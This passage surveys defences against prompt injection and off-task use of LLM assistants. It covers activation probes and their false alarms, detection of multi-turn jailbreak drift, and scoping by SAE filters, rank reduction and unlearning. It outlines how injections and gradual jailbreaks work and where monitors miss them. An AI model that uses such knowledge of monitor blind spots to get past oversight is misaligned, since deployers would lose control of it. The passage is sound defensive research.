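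Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar problem with probes like Dong and colleagues'. Seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool result, predicted injections in AgentDojo with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the model. For each attack in one format, Kale and Vishwanath therefore added two matched examples to the training data, the same moment of the same task without the injected text and a version with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The table gives the median percentage of cases flagged at a threshold of 0.5 across six models.

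| Text the agent has just read | Familiar applications: standard probe | Matched training | New applications: standard probe | Matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool result at the same moment | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attack in plain text | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

The third row matters most for an office assistant because it covers sentences that are common in email, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Even the better probe flagged a third of these in familiar applications. In new applications its scores were lower overall, so it flagged fewer of them but also missed 42% of plain-text attacks.

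A probe's false-alarm rate on normal traffic can understate how often it flags harmless notices. With thresholds set to flag 1% of normal tool results in the training applications, the standard probe flagged 22% of the harmless notices in familiar applications, while the retrained probe flagged 2%. The retrained probe also caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard one. Most of that gain came from a different way of fitting the probe, which caught 91% when applied to the original data.

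The matched examples also improved a simple classifier that counted words in the tool result. This classifier separated attacks from ordinary tool results on AgentDojo at least as well as the probe did. The probe's clearest advantage was that its threshold carried over to new applications, where the probe caught 82% of successful attacks and the word-based classifier caught 38%.

TaskTracker avoids one of these shortcuts. As Kale and Vishwanath point out, it compares the same conversation before and after the external text, so it can't rely on position in the conversation. But the difference still includes everything the document added, even harmless instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured the effect of such instructions by having Mixtral summarise 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations, which are full of requests to a different assistant. The average distance was 1.15, about twice the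 0.55 for clean documents and closer to the 1.57 for poisoned ones.

The average distance fell to 0.54 when the user insisted in the prompt that the model ignore any instructions in the conversation. Abdelnabi and colleagues infer that their detector responds to text the model is likely to treat as an instruction. A company could therefore reduce false alarms by telling the model which text to treat only as material to work on. This would not necessarily hide real attacks, since documents written to get around a similar prompt still had an average distance of 1.46.

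A user who changes the task should not set off TaskTracker, because it only needs to run when external text arrives. If a customer asks for a summary and then a translation, the second request becomes the new starting point. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested cases where users made two requests at once, and distances were still low for the clean examples, but they didn't test longer conversations in which the user's aims kept changing.

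### Drift over several turns

A user can also draw a model off task without a planted document, by leading it step by step towards something it should refuse. Each message may look acceptable, unlike the distractors that EnSToM handles, which are off topic as soon as they arrive. *Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) used a language model to write such conversations and label each turn as benign, pivoting or adversarial. For example, a user might ask about shipping delays (benign), then about ways to avoid full customs checks (pivoting), and finally for help with false documents (adversarial).

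At each user message, Kulkarni's probe reads the last token's hidden state *v*ₜ and compares it with earlier ones using five numbers:

- the length of the latest step, ‖*v*ₜ − *v*ₜ₋₁‖
- the cosine between *v*ₜ and *v*ₜ₋₁
- the total length of all steps so far
- the average length of a step
- the change in length from the previous step to the latest one.

A classifier made of 300 small decision trees takes these numbers and *v*ₜ as input. It flags the conversation if its estimated probability of an attack exceeds 0.5 at any turn.

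Suppose three messages produce the hidden states (2, 1), (5, 5) and (2, 1). Both steps have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the total is 10, the average is 5 and the change in length is 0. The cosine between each state and the next is 0.95. The total includes the detour even though the conversation ends where it started. A bank customer who asks about a lost card, then a mortgage, then the card again could produce the same pattern.

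On 797 machine-written conversations, adding the five numbers to a probe that used only *v*ₜ raised detection on Gemma 3 27B from 76.2% to 93.8%, with 3.5% of benign conversations flagged. Because the model processes the whole conversation each time, *v*ₜ already depends on the earlier messages, so the gain comes from comparing successive hidden states rather than from adding access to the history. Without *v*ₜ, the five numbers detected 87% to 93% of attacks across four models but also flagged 57% to 74% of benign conversations.

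A probe trained only on the machine-written data wrongly flagged 99.1% of benign conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats with language models. Kulkarni then trained probes on a mixture of the machine-written data, LMSYS-Chat-1M and SafeDialBench (a set of multi-turn attacks), and left out each source in turn. The table gives the range across four models as percentages.

| Source left out of training | Tested on | Attacks detected | Benign conversations flagged |
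|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 18–55 | 12–48 |
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 100 | 100 |
| SafeDialBench | SafeDialBench | 0 | – |
| None | All three | 85–89 | 2–4 |

SafeDialBench contains only attacks, so a probe trained on it can succeed by recognising the dataset's style. That would explain why the detection rate on SafeDialBench was at least 99.5% when its examples were included in training and 0% when they were not.

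Real chats also contributed little to the good overall result, since they supplied only 166 of the 963 attacks in the combined test. On LMSYS, the probe for Qwen 2.5 32B detected 55% of attacks and flagged 5.4% of benign conversations. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 conversations were attacks, it would catch 55 and raise about 535 false alarms. Kulkarni reports an overall false-alarm rate of 2.4% for this model, but the separate rates for synthetic and real conversations imply about 4.6%.

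Part of the signal may be the length of the conversation. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) traced conversations through a text-embedding model's vectors and got near-perfect detection, which it attributes largely to the number of turns. The first few turns still predicted attack outcomes better than chance. Kulkarni left the turn number out of the final probe, but the total path still grows with every message. On LMSYS, detection was 53% to 58% in conversations of up to ten turns and 31% to 42% in those with more than 20, probably because long benign conversations also range widely.

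Researchers disagree about whether the direction of movement helps detection. Kulkarni found no consistent direction across attacks, only longer paths. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which protects private information, uses the change in hidden state between turns because a user's strategy may push the model steadily one way. Both could be right, since attempts to extract private data probably have more in common than attacks in general.

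Kulkarni argues that the pivoting label is essential. With all three labels, the probes flagged 0.5% to 2% of benign synthetic conversations, compared with 50% to 59% when each conversation had a single label. However, a single label also marks the harmless opening turns of an attack as adversarial. Labelling each turn as benign or adversarial might remove most of the false alarms without the pivoting label.

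The pivoting label is more clearly useful for measuring how early the probes detect an attack. The probes flagged 22% to 26% of attacks before the first openly adversarial turn. In conversations where the pivoting phase averaged 6.7 turns instead of 1.9, they flagged 66% to 83% before that turn.

### Whether anyone authorised the change

A probe can detect an added instruction whether or not the model follows it. Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar distances whether the model carried out the instruction, refused it or didn't react to it. On attacks that Dong and colleagues kept because they had succeeded against Qwen3 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.999, so the injection was detectable in the model's hidden states even though the model followed it.

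Dong and colleagues therefore used the probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, instead of blocking the agent. On Qwen3.5 27B, this cut successful attacks from 34.6% to 0%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 92.4% to 89.7%. Adding the warning at every step cut completion to 82.4%. A false alarm does less harm than it would if the probe blocked the agent, because the agent can still finish the job.

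Predicting whether a model will obey an injected instruction requires different labels. According to *DriftNet* (2026), a method called BASIS trains probes to separate inputs the model would resist from those it would obey. But even a perfect prediction wouldn't show whether the model was allowed to obey. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the steps in an attached checklist, for example, the instructions in the checklist are part of the job. The model takes on new tasks as it reads them, much as it would with an injection, and the change in its hidden states can't show who gave permission.

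Detecting that a model has been drawn to another task means comparing that task with what the user requested. *AgentTracer* (2026) checks each step in an agent's logs against the user's intent. In 100 runs without any injected text, it wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%). It also flagged 25 other steps that manual review found to be real departures from what the user wanted, even without an attack.

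## Removing what the task does not need

If a gate misses an off-topic request, such as one for a poem or for help debugging code, the model can still fulfill it. An alternative is to remove the model's ability to do such work, so that requests don't have to be judged one by one. The idea comes from computer security, where, under the principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the access its task requires. A payroll clerk, for example, can open salary files but not the customer database. Delcourt and colleagues contrast this rule, which blocks everything by default, with the more common practice of finding abuses and blocking them one at a time.

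*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (Stephen Casper, 2023) argues that language models in high-stakes settings should have only the knowledge their application requires. Casper describes two ways to do this. Active scoping removes listed abilities, such as knowledge of how to make pathogens. Passive scoping makes the model incapable of anything except its task, so the developer doesn't have to list what to remove. It could therefore also prevent failures that nobody has anticipated, such as hidden backdoors.

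Casper doesn't expect ordinary fine-tuning to remove abilities that the new task doesn't use. Fine-tuning rewards what the model writes, so those abilities can remain in the weights. Casper cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training.

Casper also proposes demanding tests. A model without knowledge useful for bioterrorism should fail questions on the subject in rare languages, under jailbreak prompts, after a little fine-tuning, and when the user supplies relevant research papers. A probe should be unable to detect the knowledge in the model's hidden states. But the model should still pass a high-school biology exam.

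### A filter made of permitted features

Adriano Hernandez applies passive scoping to already trained models in his 2025 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*. Hernandez argues that researchers had rarely tried this by editing weights or hidden states, and proposes filters made from sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

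Such a filter starts with an SAE fitted to text from the permitted domain. The developer inserts it between two layers, where it first turns each hidden state *h* into feature activities,

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ),

and then builds a new hidden state from them,

*ĥ* = Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *c*.

Training sets the vectors *e*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ and the constants *b*ᵢ and *c*. The later layers receive *ĥ* instead of *h*, so they lose whatever the features can't express. By contrast, Shaheen and Mendelson use SAE features only to detect unwanted requests, without changing the hidden states.

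Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, which represent loans, the form of a question, and chemistry. An SAE fitted to a bank's conversations has one feature for loans, with direction (1, 0, 0), and one for questions, with direction (0, 1, 0). A mortgage question at (4, 2, 0) passes through the SAE unchanged. A question about acids at (0, 2, 5) becomes (0, 2, 0), so the later layers receive the information that it is a question but not that it concerns chemistry. The SAE would remove any other subject with its own direction in the same way, even if the developer had never thought of it.

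Real filters are unlikely to work this cleanly. An SAE often has several times as many features as a hidden state has numbers, so some combination of those features could reproduce almost any hidden state. The filter works only if the encoder, which was not trained on chemistry, does not produce that combination.

Hernandez reports that the filters increased safety compared with low-rank adapter fine-tuning and prompting, but "leave room for improvements". Those two methods may be weak baselines. A linear gate did much better than both in a project by Delcourt and colleagues, on which Hernandez also worked, so comparing the filters with a gate would be more informative.

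The filter can also damage permitted answers, because no SAE reconstructs hidden states perfectly. Chen, Engels and Tegmark note in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that a model predicts text less well when SAE reconstructions replace its hidden states. They closed 30% to 55% of the gap in prediction quality by training low-rank adapters on the model around a finished SAE. A company could train such adapters on permitted text, but part of the gap would remain.

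Fitting the SAE to a narrow domain should also help. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found that SAEs trained only on medical text reconstructed it better than SAEs trained on broad data, because all their features could be used for medicine. They aimed to make models easier to interpret, so their result is evidence that the filter can preserve permitted text, but not that it can remove other subjects. Delcourt and colleagues thought, however, that training an SAE for each application could be too expensive, and suggested adapting existing ones.

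### Limiting what the weights can compute

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, restrict the model's weights instead. They define privilege as the set of internal computations that a model can reach while it processes a request. A deployer can lower or raise this privilege at any time without retraining. One user could therefore get full access to chemistry while another gets a weakened version of the same model.

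They control privilege through the rank of the model's weight matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. Rauba and colleagues write each chosen matrix as a sum of simple terms, each the product of a column *b*ᵢ and a row *a*ᵢ, and keep only the first *g*:

*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*_*g* *a*_*g*.

Each term adds at most one direction, so the rank of *W*(*g*) is at most *g*.

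For example, the matrix *W* with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has rank 2. It is the sum of two rank-1 matrices, one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and the other with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The full matrix turns the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) into (6, 2) and (2, 6). Keeping only the first term turns both inputs into (4, 4), so the difference between them is lost. The reduced matrix always produces two equal numbers, however the prompt is worded.

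Steering, by contrast, adds a vector to a hidden state and leaves the weights unchanged. But editing hidden states can have the same effect as changing weights. In the example, removing the input's component along (1, −1) and then applying the full *W* gives exactly the same outputs as the reduced matrix. In practice, the two approaches often differ in how much of the hidden state they change. An SAE filter changes the hidden state that all later layers receive, while a reduced matrix limits only what that matrix contributes to it.

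Cutting terms from an ordinary model quickly ruins its text predictions, because it was trained with all of them present. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the factors at two ranks in every training step, the maximum and a randomly chosen lower one. The models' predictions then worsen only gradually as the rank falls.

The tests used three small models and three kinds of true-or-false problem: whether brackets match, whether one string is longer than another, and whether a string contains a shorter one. The table gives percentage accuracy at full rank and at about 6% of full rank.

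| Model | Brackets: full | Low | Length: full | Low | Contained string: full | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99 | 92 | 99 | 71 | 100 | 78 |
| Pythia 1B | 99 | 87 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 97 |

Accuracy fell mainly on the harder problems. Llama lost almost no accuracy with a sixteenth of the rank, so a large cut in privilege, as measured by rank, doesn't necessarily remove an ability.

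The rank can also vary between requests. One rule that Rauba and colleagues tested starts at the lowest rank and raises it step by step while the model remains uncertain of its answer. On the contained-string task, this let Qwen keep 90% of its full-rank accuracy with 20% of the rank on average. The same rule would be a mistake in a scoped assistant, because a model weakened in chemistry would be uncertain about a chemistry question, and raising the rank would restore the missing computation. The company would have to set a maximum rank that the rule can't exceed, however uncertain the model is.

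### Suppressing chemistry but not physics

Rauba and colleagues lowered the rank of individual matrices, rather than the whole model, to suppress particular subjects. They first reduced one matrix at a time in the feed-forward networks of Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and measured accuracy on exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Many reductions had a negligible effect, but a few clearly lowered accuracy in some subjects and not others.

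A search on the Qwen model then combined the most promising reductions. It gave each combination the score

(average accuracy on subjects to keep) − 2 × (average accuracy on subjects to suppress) − penalty,

where the penalty is 100 times any loss beyond one percentage point on a subject to keep. Suppose one more reduction lowers chemistry by 5 points and physics by 2. The score gains 0.10 for chemistry, but the extra point lost on physics costs 1.00, so the search rejects the reduction.

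The search found some combinations that suppressed only chemistry and others that suppressed both chemistry and biology. Rauba and colleagues report no degradation in other subjects at one point and "limited collateral damage" at another. The chemistry-only result is encouraging for narrow scopes because biology, which is closely related to chemistry, was among the subjects to keep.

However, these models are so small that they had little knowledge to lose. Llama 3.2 1B, twice the size of the Qwen model, answered only 33% of Delcourt and colleagues' STEM questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Rauba and colleagues don't mention holding out questions for a final test, so the best combination may partly fit the questions used to select it. The subjects to keep were all scientific or technical, so the results don't show what happened to the model's writing or its knowledge of law.

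Rauba and colleagues see no reason to expect any single rank to correspond to a particular ability. The search finds a combination that happens to reduce chemistry scores, but it doesn't identify where the model stores chemistry. They add that reducing one layer may not remove an ability entirely, because computation can spread over many layers.

They also tested whether a low rank removes an ability or only hides it. They told Pythia 1B to write a poem about the moon instead of solving the bracket problems. At ranks of 512 and above, out of a maximum of 2,048, a linear probe on the last layer could still recover the right answer almost as often as the model normally gave it. At ranks of 64 and below, both the probe and the model did little better than chance.

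This is good evidence that very low ranks destroy the computation for brackets, and it meets one of Casper's tests. The evidence for chemistry is weaker, because the selective method changes only a few matrices and Rauba and colleagues did not repeat the probe test for chemistry. They acknowledge that determined prompting or further fine-tuning may recover suppressed abilities.

### What neighbouring subjects share

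Related subjects share many features and computations, which limits every method of removal. For example, if permitted requests move hidden states along (1, 0) and requests about a neighbouring subject move them along (0.8, 0.6), the cosine between the two directions is 0.8.

If a permitted request is at (5, 0) and an unwanted request from a neighbouring task is at (4, 3), the cosine between their directions is 0.8. Active scoping deletes the neighbour's direction. This removes a component of 4 from the permitted request and leaves (1.8, −2.4), which has length 3 and points in a different direction. Passive scoping keeps only the permitted direction, so the permitted request is unchanged. But the unwanted request becomes (4, 0) and keeps 80% of its length, which may be enough for the model to answer it. If the cosine were 0.1, active scoping would shorten the permitted request by less than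 1%, and passive scoping would leave the unwanted request with only 10% of its length.

Experiments with individual features show this trade-off. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. Reducing single biology features made the models fail some questions in WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, with minimal side-effects outside biology, though harmless biology knowledge could still be damaged. Acting on several features at once removed knowledge of several topics, but the side-effects were at least as large as those of an existing unlearning technique.

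In Farrell and colleagues' tests, setting features to zero did not work. They had to scale the features negatively, for example by changing an activity of 3 to −30, which pushes the hidden state away from the subject instead of just omitting it. SAE filters only omit, so they may not work either. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a filter omits everything outside the permitted features, while zeroing a few biology features leaves many others that may carry the same information.

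Even a feature whose meaning seems clear can affect unrelated tasks. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues strengthened features associated with refusal. The model resisted more jailbreaks, but its factual recall and reasoning got worse as they increased the strength, even on safe questions. They found no refusals among the model's benchmark answers, so extra caution doesn't explain the drop. Either the features also contribute to other tasks, or such large changes disturb later layers.

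*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) balances forgetting and usefulness better by changing SAE features only when a classifier detects the unwanted subject, which leaves the model unchanged for other requests. But the method then depends on a gate again, and if the classifier misses a request, the model still has all its knowledge.

Keeping knowledge out of a model's training data seems to cause less damage than removing it later. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models trained from the start on data without hazardous biology. In the most effective version, the researchers filtered 500 billion tokens of general training text and another 50 billion for a final stage. The models scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio without a notable loss of unrelated knowledge, though "unrelated" again excludes the subjects closest to hazardous biology. Few companies can train a model from scratch for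 one chatbot. Casper adds that models can probably learn harmful skills from harmless-looking data, and that very strict filtering might leave them too weak to be useful.

In the comments on the 2023 post, Casper suggests a way to measure damage to neighbouring subjects. Researchers would remove each of several subjects in turn and test every resulting model on all of them, which gives a grid of scores. A good method would lower a score only where the tested subject is the one removed. Rauba and colleagues' chemistry experiment amounts to one row of such a grid. For a bank that wants its model to discuss mortgages but not tax, the relevant score would be the one for mortgages after tax knowledge is removed.

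### What the developer has to know in advance

The methods differ in how much information about unwanted requests they require.

| Method | Information about permitted work | Information about unwanted work |
|---|---|---|
| SAE filter (Hernandez) | Text from the domain | None |
| Rank reduction by subject (Rauba and colleagues) | Questions on subjects to keep | Questions on subjects to suppress |
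| Negative scaling of features (Farrell and colleagues) | Tests for side-effects | Features related to the subject |
| Filtered training data (EleutherAI) | Tests for side-effects | A way to recognise the text |

Pruning also starts from what the model is permitted to do. *FineScope* (2025) uses SAE features to pick examples of the wanted domain from a large unlabelled collection, uses those examples to guide which parts of the model to remove, and then fine-tunes what is left. The method is meant to produce a smaller specialist model, but Casper expects this kind of compression to remove abilities outside the target task too.

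The SAE filter fits a company's position most closely, since it needs only examples of legitimate requests. But like gates trained on such requests alone, it can't distinguish an unwanted subject from an unusual but valid request. If a bank's examples contain no questions about inherited debts, the filter may remove the part of the hidden state that represents inheritance. A gate would visibly reject the customer's request. The filtered model might instead give a fluent answer that ignores the inheritance, and the bank would find this harder to notice.

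### A model that cannot answer may still try

Removing an ability doesn't teach an assistant to decline requests for it. A model without medical knowledge may guess at a dose instead of saying that it can't help. For models that use different groups of weights for different tokens, Delcourt and colleagues also considered fixing the choice of groups after the system prompt, to stop the model from drifting into other abilities. They had not tested this idea enough to know whether it worked, and they expected to need a second method, such as circuit breakers, to make the model refuse.

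Removal can make refusal harder, because the model has to recognise a medical question to decline it. A commenter on Casper's post raised a similar concern about deception, which a model should be able to recognise in others even if it can't practise it. A company could avoid this problem by placing a gate at a layer before the SAE filter, where the hidden states still contain information about the subject. The filter would then limit the damage from requests that the gate misses.

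For assistants that can take actions, *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that least privilege should be enforced outside the model. The model proposes an action, and a separate program checks it against the permissions the user has granted and the source of the instruction. The program then allows the action, narrows it or refers it to a person. If a bank's assistant were summarising a customer's letter that contained a planted instruction to access other accounts, the program could block that access because the summary doesn't require it. The program doesn't need to infer anyone's intentions, and the model keeps all its abilities for the permitted task. But writing a poem or giving medical advice requires no tool, so this check can't keep a chatbot on topic.
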